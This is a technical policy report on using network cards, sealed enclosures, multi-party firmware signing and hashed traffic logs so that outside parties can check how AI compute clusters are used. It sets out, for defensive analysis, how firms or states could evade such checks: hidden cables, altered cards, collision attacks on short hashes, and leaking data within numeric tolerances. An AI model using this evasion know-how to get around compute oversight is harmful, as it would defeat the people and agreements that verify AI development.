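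Sealed devices of this general kind already exist. When Petrie and Aarne wrote in April 2025, four products had the highest rating under FIPS 140, the American standard for cryptographic hardware. Nobody had publicly broken any of the four, although researchers had broken an older IBM device. Those products protect only cryptographic hardware. An enclosure around an AI server would also have to let out the heat of chips that use up to 1,200 watts each, and any opening for air or coolant could give an attacker a way in.

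An enclosure around the card alone would protect its keys but wouldn't stop the owner from adding an unapproved card. To prevent that, the enclosure has to surround the whole server or rack, and every network connection leaving it has to go through an approved card.

Simple seals are easier to add, but experts have defeated some of those used in the Cold War. Petrie and Aarne think it would still be hard to open a large share of a data centre's devices without anyone noticing, especially with cameras running. Ruiloba Portilla adds that the cameras must also reveal any tampering and that inspectors must check them on site.

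Random inspections work much better against widespread tampering than against a few altered cards. If the owner of a cluster with 16,384 cards has altered 1% of them, inspectors who examine 300 at random have about a 95% chance of finding at least one, assuming they always recognise an altered card. If the owner has altered only four, the chance is about 7%. Repeating the inspection with a new random sample every month for a year raises it to 59%, provided the owner leaves the altered cards in place. Since a few compromised devices could be enough to bridge two clusters, inspectors would have to concentrate on the places where a bridge is most useful.

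An inventory of each card's signed identity, server, slot, and attached cable would make these inspections more effective. Inspectors could then look for unlisted equipment as well as check what is listed. The owner should have to hand over every broken card, because it could otherwise report a few altered ones as lost.

### Cross-checks and locked accelerators

Other measurements can expose traffic that avoids the cards. In the earlier 70-billion-parameter example, each GPU sends up to 35 gigabytes per training step. If the owner declares that training run and the cards record only 5 gigabytes, the rest may have left by another route. But if the owner claims to be running a finished model, 5 gigabytes may look normal. The verifier would then need other evidence, such as power use, which Petrie and Aarne consider difficult to fake without physical changes.

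Baker and colleagues recommend combining evidence from sources with different weaknesses. Their six layers of verification include whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence as well as technical devices. An employee who installed a hidden cable could reveal it even if every card and meter missed it. These human sources are also available sooner. Baker and colleagues think owners could probably get around the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress.

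A stronger measure is to make the accelerator work only with an approved card. The owner would then gain nothing by removing the card, and a hidden network path would be useless if the accelerator accepted only data that an approved card had authenticated. The accelerator would have to support this, so a card maker couldn't add it alone.

People would also try to break such a lock. *FACEB13D exploit* (Krohn, 2026) describes how hackers restored the full computing speed and memory of a GPU that NVIDIA had sold in a restricted form for cryptocurrency mining. That was a commercial restriction on one product, and a lock designed for governance could be much stronger. But the owner would have years to attack it, and a method that worked on one accelerator might work on all of them.

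### A firm under audit and a determined state

How strong the protection must be depends on who might cheat. The table builds on Petrie and Aarne's descriptions of different adversaries, and its last row is a judgement based on the evidence above.

| | Firm under domestic audit | State cheating in secret | State openly breaking a treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| People available | A few trusted employees | Possibly hundreds of specialists | Possibly thousands |
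| Main deterrent | Inspections, whistleblowers and penalties | Inspections and foreign intelligence | Loss of the hardware's use |
| Protection needed | Current cards in sealed servers, with an inventory and surprise inspections | Cards and enclosures that have withstood expert attack, plus independent evidence | Enclosures that disable the accelerators before anyone can bypass them |

An imperfect card could be good enough for a domestic firm, because the firm would have to keep the deception going for months and every technician involved could report it. These obstacles do not guarantee compliance. Petrie and Aarne mention the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which dozens of employees took part in technical changes that let cars pass tests they should have failed.

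Current cards are not secure enough to bind a state. A state can employ specialists in hardware attacks, and it may even have helped design the enclosure and so had a chance to leave a subtle weakness in it. The equipment would also be inexpensive. If the tools to attack one card cost $1,000 and the state bought a separate set for each of the 16,384 cards, it would spend about $16 million. That is about 2% of the cost of the cluster's GPUs, at nacicankaya's price of $12 million for 256. The main obstacles would be the labour and the risk of discovery.

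Ansari argues that governance hardware should aim to reveal tampering, as International Atomic Energy Agency safeguards do, rather than to resist it perfectly. That would be enough for a card that only measures traffic, but not for one meant to restrain a state that has openly left an agreement and no longer cares whether anyone detects the tampering.

### A red-team test

Baker and colleagues call for red teaming, in which experts try to defeat a system before anyone depends on it. A useful test would put 32 servers with governance cards in sealed enclosures and give the attackers the physical possession, administrator passwords and time between inspections that an owner would have under a real scheme. They would try to run a training job across servers that aren't allowed to communicate, without the inspectors finding out.

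One team would have five people, three months and $100,000, roughly what a dishonest firm might risk. A second team would have 50 specialists, a year, $20 million and the full design documents. Both could use any of the owner's five options. The inspectors would have the attestations, the inventory, the cameras and the power readings. They would also examine identical servers that had only honest repairs, so the test would measure false accusations as well as missed violations.

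The organisers should record how much work it takes to defeat the first card separately from how much each later card takes. If the first took a year and the next took an hour, a state could extend the attack to its whole fleet. If every card took weeks of skilled work and the tampering left marks that inspectors could find, mass tampering would be a poor option even for a state, and inspectors could focus on the few places where a single altered card would be enough.

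## Who signs the firmware and sets the policy

Control over a network card consists of four powers, which different parties can hold. Whoever signs the firmware can change what the card does. Whoever issues device identities decides which cards others accept as genuine. Whoever sets the traffic policy decides which packets the card counts, passes or drops, and whoever can change the card's mode can turn off enforcement.

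The table shows who holds each power today. The vendors' documents are much clearer about Nitro and BlueField than about the other two.

| Power | AWS Nitro | NVIDIA BlueField | Intel IPU | AMD Pensando |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signing firmware | AWS | NVIDIA, but the operator can sign the card's operating system | Presumably Intel | Presumably AMD |
| Issuing identities | Presumably AWS | NVIDIA, with spare slots for customers' certificates | Unclear | Unclear |
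| Writing traffic policy | AWS, with tenants setting rules for their own networks | The operator | The operator | The operator |
| Switching the mode | AWS | The operator, and the host's administrator unless locked out | Unclear | Unclear |

*Intel® IPU E2200* (Fleming, Chang et al., 2025) describes a separate processor that manages secure boot, but not who holds the signing keys. Intel lets customers run their own software on the Arm cores of its E2100 card. AMD reports that a cloud company combined its own packet-processing code with a policy design that AMD supplies for its Pensando cards.

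A vendor can therefore sign firmware that changes how a card counts traffic, and an operator can change the rules without touching the firmware. An outside verifier has none of the four powers unless someone grants it one. It may also depend on the vendor to know which firmware hashes to expect. NVIDIA announces in *Changes in This Release* that it will stop packaging these reference values with its ConnectX firmware and supply them through its own online service.

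Preventing the operator from changing the mode is also hard because, according to NVIDIA's *Initial Configuration*, nobody can block a BlueField card's own operating system from changing it. However, NVIDIA sells one product, the BFx H20 converged accelerator, that works only in NIC mode, so it could presumably also make a card that works only in Zero Trust mode.

### Which keys the customer can replace

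A BlueField card checks its software in layers, and the lowest layer is start-up code that nobody can change. NVIDIA's *Secure Boot* explains that this code reads a public key from outside the chip and compares the key's hash with one stored in the chip's fuses, which a manufacturer can burn only once. The card arrives with the hash already in place, so the customer can't substitute another key.

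The operator has much more freedom over the operating system, which is in a higher layer. The card comes with certificates from NVIDIA and Microsoft, but NVIDIA's *Arm OS Secure Boot (Configured from UEFI)* explains how to replace them all and boot a system that neither company has signed. The operator can also turn off the signature check in a menu whose factory password is "bluefield". A metering program on the Arm cores would therefore run in a layer that the operator controls.

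The rules for the network firmware are less clear. NVIDIA's *Secure Firmware Update*, an older manual for ConnectX cards, gives a procedure for customers to sign firmware with their own keys. The customer puts eight public keys into a firmware image and signs it. But a card accepts an image only if the firmware already running recognises the signing key. The manual doesn't explain how a customer's first image would pass that check without NVIDIA's help.

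Other devices in a server may have weaker protection. Eclypsium's *The Keys to the Kingdom and the Intel Boot Process* describes management controllers that check firmware only when installing it, or that keep their keys in rewritable memory. An owner who can write to that memory directly could replace both the firmware and the key.

### Giving the verifier a key

Some cards already divide the signing power. Intel's N3000, an FPGA card, has one root key that belongs to Intel and protects the board's controller, and another that belongs to the customer and protects the FPGA's circuits. Intel's *Security User Guide* warns that until the customer installs its key, the card loads the customer's circuits without checking them. A governance card could have a similar slot for a verifier's key, but the verifier would have to install its key before the owner could install one there.

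The secure boot requirements from the Open Compute Project, an industry group that publishes data centre designs, go further and call for a complete transfer of control, in which a customer's keys can invalidate the supplier's. This would protect a customer who distrusts the supplier, but it would help a verifier only if the new keys belonged to a group that the owner couldn't outvote.

*SNO*, a research paper by Liao, Wu and colleagues, describes a design that gives a cloud customer protected space to run custom circuits on the operator's FPGA SmartNIC. The vendor puts a secret key in the chip's fuses and supplies a boot image that the operator can't alter. A protected program then loads the customer's circuits, and a guard encrypts everything that passes between those circuits and the operator's part of the card. The guard added less than 96 nanoseconds of delay.

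A verifier could take the customer's place and run its own meter there. However, the design assumes that the vendor is honest and that the operator follows the agreed procedures. It has no defence against denial of service, so an owner could keep traffic from reaching the meter.

### Who should approve changes

There are four main ways to assign the power to change a governance card.

| Who approves changes | Who can act alone | Main advantage | Main weakness |
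|---|---|---|---|
| The vendor | The vendor | Fast repairs | Its home government may be able to compel it |
| One government | That government | Direct enforcement of the law | Foreign owners have little reason to accept it |
| The operator, with audits | The operator | Little change to existing clusters | An auditor finds a violation only afterwards |
| Several parties | Nobody | One stolen key is not enough | Slow repairs and possible deadlock |

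AWS is a good model for the operator's side of an audited system. According to AWS's *Change management for the Nitro System*, several people have to approve each change, and only an automated process can use the signing key. That process logs every signature. An auditor could compare the log with the firmware versions that cards report and investigate any version missing from the log.

But the reviewers all work under AWS's rules, and a log can be incomplete. Petrie and Aarne point out that a signature easily proves someone approved an update, but proving that nobody approved one would probably require evidence from every device that holds the key. Audits could still be enough for a domestic regulator that can question staff and impose fines.

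A vendor can promise not to misuse its key, but a government may be able to legally compel it to break that promise. In 2016, an American court ordered Apple to create software that would weaken the passcode protection on an iPhone. Apple challenged the order, and the government withdrew its request after finding another way into the phone. No appeals court decided whether a company has to write and sign such software. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations to support state intelligence work, so a Chinese vendor would also have difficulty reassuring foreign customers.

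A government can also prevent a vendor from signing or delivering an update. In 2019 the United States barred American companies from supplying Huawei without a licence. A temporary licence that allowed support for Huawei's existing phones and networks expired in August 2020. Similar restrictions could stop a vendor from fixing the firmware on cards already installed in a foreign cluster.

### Approval by three of five parties

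Petrie and Aarne propose that a card accept an update only if at least a set number of authorised parties have signed it. Their sample code hashes the new firmware and checks each signature against that hash and the signer's public key. It ignores signatures from unauthorised parties and counts each authorised party only once.

Suppose the five parties are the governments of X and Y, the card's vendor, an association of cluster owners, and an independent laboratory, and an update needs three signatures. X, the vendor and the laboratory can then approve a stricter limit on traffic even if Y and the owners object. If Y, the owners and the laboratory refuse to sign, the update fails because only two possible signers remain.

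| Signatures required | Parties needed to approve an update | Parties needed to block it | Keys the group can lose and still approve updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 5 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 4 of 5 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 5 of 5 | 5 | 1 | 0 |

These numbers hold only if the parties are independent. If the vendor and the laboratory are both based in X, and X can compel them, X controls three votes, including its own, and can approve or block any update by itself. The members should therefore be chosen so that no government can compel more than two of them, counting its own representative.

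The threshold check also has to be in code that the vendor can't replace alone. On a card that accepts any firmware with NVIDIA's signature, NVIDIA could sign a version without the check. The five parties could instead share the vendor's key using a threshold signature, where three shares together produce one ordinary signature. The card would need no new checking code, but everyone would have to trust that the vendor hadn't kept a complete copy of the key.

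### Updates that the owner doesn't install

The card accepts an update with three signatures, but someone still has to install it. Petrie and Aarne consider voluntary installation sufficient for attestation. The card's signed statement identifies the rules in force, so a verifier can reject a statement based on old rules.

An owner who dislikes a new limit enforced by firmware can keep the old version. Petrie and Aarne propose an expiring licence that specifies a minimum firmware version. Their guarantee processor would stop the accelerator if its licence had expired or its firmware was too old. A network card could stop only the traffic that passes through it, so the GPUs in an NVLink rack could continue working together.

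The issuer can deliver the licence by any channel, including a data diode (a link that carries information in only one direction), so the cluster doesn't need an internet connection. However, it must have a clock that the owner can't alter. A device could count its processor's cycles instead, but an owner might then leave the device idle to save up permitted time.

With a three-month licence, an owner who has just renewed can ignore a new rule for three months. A one-week licence shortens that delay, but a technical failure or political dispute at the issuer could then stop every cluster within a week. Expiry dates have caused large outages before, as in December 2018, when an expired certificate in Ericsson's software cut off mobile data for millions of O2 customers in Britain.

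Petrie and Aarne suggest a fallback mode that nobody can revoke, in which the hardware keeps working at reduced speed. On a network card, this could be a slow connection. It would lessen buyers' fear of a remote shutdown, but if the fallback had a security flaw, the parties couldn't fix it without the owner's cooperation. Its speed would also be hard to choose, because it would have to be slow enough that owners still need the licence but fast enough to be much better than an outage.

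### Rollback, urgent repairs and stolen keys

A valid signature doesn't show that firmware is still safe. Last year's version remains correctly signed even after someone finds a serious flaw in it, and an owner could reinstall it to exploit the flaw. Rollback protection prevents this. *The evolving landscape of secure boot and device attestation* (Gupta, 2025) describes a method in which the chip keeps a security version number in its fuses. If the number is 7, the card rejects firmware numbered 6, and the number can only rise because nobody can restore a burned fuse. ConnectX firmware can also contain a list of forbidden versions, and whoever signs the firmware controls that list.

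Astera Labs' *Securing Connectivity Starts at Power-On* warns that strict rollback protection can make it harder to recover from a bad release. If version 8 is faulty and the fuses already require it, the operator can't return to version 7. The signers would have to reissue the old code as version 9, which takes three new signatures under a 3-of-5 rule.

Petrie and Aarne would allow lower signing thresholds for some changes, such as adjusting a limit within an agreed range. This works because a card can check whether a number is in range, but it can't determine whether new code is a harmless repair. A lower threshold for urgent patches would therefore also make it easier for an attacker to get malicious code approved. It would be safer to keep enough signers on call and let owners disconnect vulnerable cards until the patch is signed.

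Theft of signing keys is a realistic danger. In 2022 hackers stole two of NVIDIA's code-signing certificates, and criminals used them to make malware look like NVIDIA software. Both certificates had expired, but Windows could still accept drivers signed with them. These were not the keys for network card firmware, but the theft shows that a large vendor can lose control of its signing keys and that stolen keys may remain usable after their certificates expire.

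If a card's permanent root key only authorises other keys, which sign the firmware, the vendor can cancel a stolen signing key without replacing the chip. Intel's *Security User Guide* for the D5005, another FPGA card, describes an update in which Intel signs the new firmware with a different key and supplies a separate file that cancels the old key. An owner who wants to use the stolen key would not install that file, so a verifier has to demand proof of the cancellation or make the next licence depend on it.

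Under a 3-of-5 rule, a thief with one key can't approve anything, and the other four parties can sign an update that replaces the stolen key. Replacing a key takes work even when it is planned. From February 2026, NVIDIA signed new BlueField-3 firmware releases only under Microsoft's 2023 certificate authority, so operators had to update their servers' lists of trusted certificates. Otherwise, secure boot could reject the start-up program that the server loads from the card.

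### Open designs for the root of trust

Caliptra is an open-source root of trust that chip makers can build into processors and network chips. Its founders are AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, and major technical decisions need three-quarters of the vote, according to CHIPS Alliance (2025), which hosts the project. Caliptra authenticates firmware and can sign attestations for other parts of the chip, according to the CHIPS Alliance specification. It can also require both the chip maker and the owner to sign its own firmware, which is a simple form of multi-party approval.

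A card maker could also place an OpenTitan security chip beside the main chip to check the firmware before the main chip starts.

Either design would let both sides examine how a card verifies signatures, but the manufacturer still decides whose signatures count by choosing which key hash to put in the fuses. The founders' vote on Caliptra's design does not give them joint control over a particular card's firmware. A governance scheme would have to add the five public keys and the threshold rule before the card left the factory.

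### Quantum-resistant signatures

Today's cards mostly use RSA or elliptic-curve signatures, which a sufficiently powerful quantum computer could forge. NVIDIA's ConnectX manual specifies RSA keys for firmware. BlueField's operating system can use RSA or elliptic-curve keys, and NVIDIA lists elliptic-curve signatures for attestation on its switches. Petrie and Aarne recommend quantum-resistant signatures for governance hardware.

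The matter became more urgent on 5 December 2026. *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* announced that unreleased AI models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, though not in the newer American post-quantum standards. The statement names no algorithms, so it doesn't show whether network cards are affected.

One of those standards, ML-DSA, produces signatures of up to 4,627 bytes, compared with 96 for a 384-bit elliptic-curve signature. The extra size hardly matters in a firmware file of several megabytes. The start-up code is a harder problem because nobody can update it. If it can check only RSA signatures, a complete switch requires new chips. A vendor can add a quantum-resistant check to later firmware, but an attacker who forges the RSA signature can load firmware without that check.

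Some components are further along in adopting quantum-resistant protection. Intel (2026) reports it for microcode, the low-level code in its server processors, and Caliptra 2.0 added ML-DSA, a quantum-resistant signature algorithm. This doesn't show that Intel's IPU or any other card already has such protection.

During the transition to quantum-resistant signatures, vendors could put both an old and a new signature on each firmware file. NVIDIA's manual already describes double signing with 2,048-bit and 4,096-bit RSA keys, so that older and newer firmware can accept the same update. New cards would have to require the quantum-resistant signature, because a card that accepted either one would be as weak as the old cards.

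Approval by several parties doesn't remove this risk. If all five use the same algorithm and someone breaks it, the attacker can forge three signatures as easily as one. Each party could instead sign every update with two unrelated algorithms, and the card could require both signatures to be valid.

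## Logs that outside verifiers can trust without seeing the workload

Even if several parties approve a card's firmware, a verifier still needs evidence from the card, and an owner won't hand over traffic that contains model weights or customers' data. The card can instead send the verifier hashes of its traffic. Nobody can recover the data from a good hash, but anyone who later receives the data can hash it again and compare, so the owner can't pass off different data as the original.

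Nobody has built a complete system of this kind with network cards. The most detailed design, Cankaya's, uses taps such as the Secure Gateway Device, but most of its steps would also work with a network card.

### From a packet to an audit

Suppose a card sends a block of gradients to another server.

1. The card hashes the contents of each packet, or of a group of packets. It numbers each hash and signs it with its private key.
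2. The verifier receives the hashes, notes the time and stores them. The owner gets an identical copy and checks that the card sent only correct hashes.
3. The owner keeps the original data, or whatever it needs to regenerate them. It also writes a manifest, which lists the file or job behind each hash.
4. Weeks later, the verifier picks hashes at random and sends its choice over a one-way link to a sealed facility inside the owner's data centre.
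5. The owner gives the facility the original data, the manifest entries and the details needed to repeat the computation.
6. The owner, the verifier and a third party each have their own computer there. All three compare the data with the hashes, repeat the computation and check it against the rules.
7. If the computers agree, the facility releases a minimal result, such as the list of hashes that passed.

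The card could add a timestamp in step 1, but Cankaya's taps don't, because the last digits of a precise time could carry a hidden message. A time rounded to the second would be safer, since both sides could compare it with their own clocks.

If the owner can't produce data that match a hash, it fails the audit outright. If the data match but the repeated computation gives a different result, the owner may have lied or a machine may have malfunctioned, so the parties must investigate. If the three computers disagree, nothing leaves the facility. A dishonest verifier could cause a disagreement to send itself one bit of information, so Cankaya would limit how many faults the parties tolerate.

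Repeating AI computations requires fast GPUs, which neither side can fully trust. Cankaya would therefore give the GPU only the inputs and keep the claimed output on a small, simple computer, which compares it with the GPU's result. A sabotaged GPU couldn't fake a match because it wouldn't have the claimed output.

### How many records to check

If the owner has misreported a share p of the records and the verifier checks k of them at random, the chance of finding at least one false record is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Cankaya and colleagues give the example of an owner who misreports 0.1% of records. The chance that 3,200 checks all miss is 0.999^3,200, or about 4%, so the verifier has about a 96% chance of catching the owner. The total number of records hardly matters, so a large cluster needs no more checks than a small one.

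The formula assumes that the owner can't predict the verifier's choice, that a check always exposes a false record, and that the log contains some record of the forbidden traffic. Like random inspections of cards, random checks of records work best against widespread cheating. A copy of a 70-billion-parameter model takes up 140 gigabytes, which is 0.003% of what a full 400-gigabit link carries in a day. If the owner sent one copy and misreported it, 3,200 checks of that day's records would have about a 10% chance of finding it. The verifier would need roughly 98,000 checks for a 96% chance.

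A manifest can narrow the verifier's search. If the owner has to label model files, for example, the verifier can check a larger share of them. The labels may be false, but random checks of the other files would test for that.

### How large the log would be

Amodo Design recommends hashes of at least 16 bytes. A full 400-gigabit link carries about 5.5 million 9,000-byte frames per second, so one 16-byte hash per frame produces about 88 megabytes per second, or 7.6 terabytes per day. Hashing frames in larger groups shrinks the log, as the table shows for traffic in one direction.

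| Frames per hash | Log per link per day | Log for 16,384 links per day | Data needed to check one hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.6 TB | 125 PB | 9 kilobytes |
| 100 | 76 GB | 1.25 PB | 0.9 megabytes |
| 10,000 | 0.76 GB | 12.5 TB | 90 megabytes |

The drawback of larger groups is that each check involves more data and computing. Cankaya and colleagues note that, at the extreme, checking a single hash for a month of traffic would require the facility to repeat a month of work.

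A hash tree avoids most of this trade-off. The card hashes each frame, then repeatedly hashes the results in pairs until one hash is left. If it sends the verifier only that last hash, once a second, a link produces less than 3 megabytes a day, even with 32-byte hashes. To prove what one frame contained, the owner supplies the frame and the 23 other hashes needed to recompute the last one.

The longer, 32-byte hashes are worth having because they put a deliberate search for matching files out of reach. With 16-byte hashes, the chance of an accidental match is negligible, but an owner could alter a forbidden file and an innocent one until both have the same hash, then send the first and show inspectors the second. This takes about 2 × 10¹⁹ attempts. For a different attack, Cankaya and colleagues assume a specialised chip that makes 2 × 10¹⁴ attempts per second, and expect 10 to 100 times fewer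 in practice. Even at the slowest of these speeds, one chip would need less than five months to find a match.

### What the owner has to keep

Storing the original data is much harder than storing the log. In the earlier training example, each GPU sends 35 gigabytes every 10 seconds, or about 300 terabytes a day. A cluster of 16,384 GPUs would produce 5 exabytes a day, far too much to store.

The owner could keep the training data, code and saved copies of the model, and regenerate the traffic when challenged. Alternatively, the verifier could issue its challenges within a minute. The owner would then need to hold only about 210 gigabytes per GPU at any time and could delete whatever the verifier didn't choose. But the verifier could no longer go back to old traffic with new questions or better software.

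Unlike a tap, a card can hash data before encrypting it, so the owner doesn't have to save the encryption keys for a later audit.

### What a matching hash leaves open

A matching hash proves that the owner has supplied the data the card processed, but not that the log is complete. Numbering the hashes exposes missing entries, but traffic on a cable that bypasses the card never gets a number, so it leaves no gap. A log from existing cards would also cover only a sample of the traffic on a 400-gigabit link, since no current DPU has hashed all the traffic on such a link.

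The hash also doesn't show where the data came from. An owner could send gradients from a secret training run and declare them as the product of a permitted one. To rule this out, the facility has to run the declared code and check whether it produces the same data. Someone must still decide whether the code, training data and model comply with the rules, which may take judgement, for instance about whether a model's answers helped with a forbidden use.

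### Why repeated runs can differ

Computers round most of the numbers in AI calculations, so the order of addition affects the result. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits. Adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which it rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008 and rounds to 1,010.

On a GPU, the order often depends on how many requests the software processes together, which varies with demand, as *DiFR* (2025) explains. Different hardware or software can also change the order. In training, the differences can accumulate until an honest rerun ends with different weights, according to *Hawkeye* (Badash, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026). A single different bit completely changes a hash, so even a tiny discrepancy makes the check fail.

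One response is to accept small differences. *TAO* (2025) sets a tolerance for each operation in a neural network, and *DiFR* uses statistical tests when the equipment varies. But an owner can hide information within the tolerance. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a cluster of 200,000 GPUs answering users' requests could leak 40 megabits per second this way, or a one-terabyte model in under three days.

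The other response is to reproduce the calculation exactly. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) found that common inference software gives repeatable results if the owner records the GPU model, the exact weights, the software versions, how the work was divided among GPUs, and the number of requests in each batch. The software must also avoid operations whose order depends on which part of the chip finishes first. Cankaya then reproduced results from several types of NVIDIA GPU in software, without using the same hardware.

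This is strong evidence that inference can be checked exactly, though the emulator is a slow proof of concept. Large training runs are harder to check because the facility also has to reproduce the order in which thousands of GPUs combined their gradients.

Training checks could also take a lot of computation. A gradient block may contain sums from many servers, so checking it can mean repeating the whole step. For the 70-billion-parameter model with 4 million tokens per step, repeating one step would take almost nine minutes on eight GPUs that each sustain 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. Checking 3,200 different steps would take 19 days if the owner had saved the model at every step. If the owner saved it only every 100 steps, the facility would have to repeat about 50 steps per check and would need about 400 GPUs, or 2.4% of a 16,384-GPU cluster, to finish in the same time. Cankaya wants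 verification to cost less than 10% of the monitored hardware, and ideally less than 1%.

Shavit proposed a less demanding log in 2023. The AI chips would occasionally save a hash of the weights in their memory, and the verifier would repeat selected parts of the training between saved copies of the weights. This takes far fewer hashes, but it needs firmware on the AI chip and doesn't record network traffic.

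### What the log itself gives away

Even without payloads, a log of times and sizes can reveal a lot about a workload. *SkeletonHunter* (Liu, Qian and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that Alibaba Cloud uses to find network faults. The company can't inspect its customers' models, so the system uses regular bursts of traffic to infer which network paths each training job depends on. It monitors about 2,000 jobs at a time on a cloud with more than 40,000 GPUs. A verifier with a detailed log from every card could use the same regularity to estimate the size of a cluster, the length of a training step and how engineers had divided the model.

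For inference, the risk extends to users. *Whisper Leak* (2025) shows, across 28 models, that an eavesdropper can infer a conversation's topic from the size and timing of encrypted packets. *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (2026) also covers attempts to identify the model and an AI agent's task. Both papers concern traffic between users or agents and a model, so they matter more for logs at the edge of a data centre than for logs of gradients.

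Hashes can also leak predictable data. If a packet contains one token from a vocabulary of 200,000 and nothing else that varies, the verifier can hash every possibility and find the match. Cankaya and colleagues suggest sending at least 10 tokens together or hashing 100 frames at a time. Nobody could guess a block of gradients, but a verifier could still test whether a file it already has, such as a public model, crossed the link. A card could prevent this by mixing a secret random number into each hash and giving the number to the owner, who would reveal it in an audit.

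There are three main ways to limit what the log's times and sizes disclose.

| Method | What the verifier learns | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Aggregate counters | Total traffic per hour or day | No way to check individual transfers |
| Delayed release | The detailed log, after several months | A forbidden run may be over by then |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | Whether a particular claim is true | Very slow for AI computations |

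Aggregate counters suit a limit on traffic between groups of servers, because the verifier needs only the total. A hash tree works better when the owner will release the log later, because the verifier receives the last hash immediately and can use it to detect any changes the owner makes while the log is secret.

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Cankaya cites a system that needs 803 seconds on one GPU to prove that a 13-billion-parameter model processed 2,048 tokens correctly. At that speed, 100 GPUs could produce about 11,000 proofs a day. If all of them succeeded, the verifier could be 95% confident that less than 0.028% of that day's requests broke the rules. A fleet of 200,000 GPUs could spare 100 of them for this work, but these proofs use whole numbers and don't reproduce a GPU's exact rounding. Proving that a card's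 traffic counts add up to less than a limit should be far easier, since it takes only additions and a comparison.

### TNIC, the nearest working card

TNIC, an FPGA-based card from Giantsidi and colleagues, comes closest to producing such evidence. They designed it for cloud computers that may send each other false information.

Before use, each card has to prove what it is running. The manufacturer puts a unique secret key in the chip. At start-up, the firmware measures the card's control program, creates a new key pair, and signs the measurement and the new public key with the chip's secret key. The company that supplies the card's circuit design sends the card a random number, checks the signed reply, and only then sends the design and the keys for communicating with other cards.

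For each message, the sending card computes a keyed hash of the contents, its own ID and a counter that rises by one each time. The receiving card, which has the same key, repeats the calculation and accepts the message only if the hash matches and the counter has the expected value. The host therefore can't forge, repeat or reorder messages, or give two recipients different messages with the same number. Giantsidi and colleagues used a proof tool to confirm these properties for the protocol, though not for the physical card.

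The card can also protect a log kept in the host's ordinary memory. It numbers and authenticates each entry, so deleting an entry leaves a gap in the numbering unless it is among the newest. To detect missing entries at the end of the log, a verifier would also have to get the current count from the card. In another application, a witness audits a machine by replaying its log and comparing the results with those of a reference program.

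TNIC would need several changes to serve an outside verifier. Anyone who can check its keyed hashes can also forge them, so the log would need public-key signatures. The design's security depends on trusting the manufacturer and the chip's packaging, and one card supports at most 32 connections. Giantsidi and colleagues estimated that the log accepts 158,000 entries per second, based on tests on ordinary computers with added delays to imitate the card. A full 400-gigabit link carries 35 times as many large frames per second. Hashing 100 frames at a time would let the log keep up, but the card would still have to hash all the data.

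### What a pilot must demonstrate

A pilot should run a real training job on a few dozen servers whose cards hash all or a sample of the traffic between GPUs. The testers would compare the cards' counts with the switches' counts to find missing records. They would then issue 3,200 challenges and measure how many the owner could answer, how long the answers took, and what they cost.

The most important result would be how often an honest owner's records don't match when the facility repeats the computation. If 0.1% didn't match, an audit with 3,200 checks would produce about three false alarms. To keep the chance of any false alarm in such an audit below 1%, the mismatch rate would have to be below about one in 320,000.

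One team of attackers would then play a dishonest owner. In one trial it would falsify 0.1% of the records, and in another it would hide a single copy of a model. A second team would play a dishonest verifier, with access to the log and the audit results but not to the servers. It would try to work out the model's size, the number of copies in training and the length of each step. If it learned more than the owner had agreed to disclose, the log would need fewer details or a longer delay before release.
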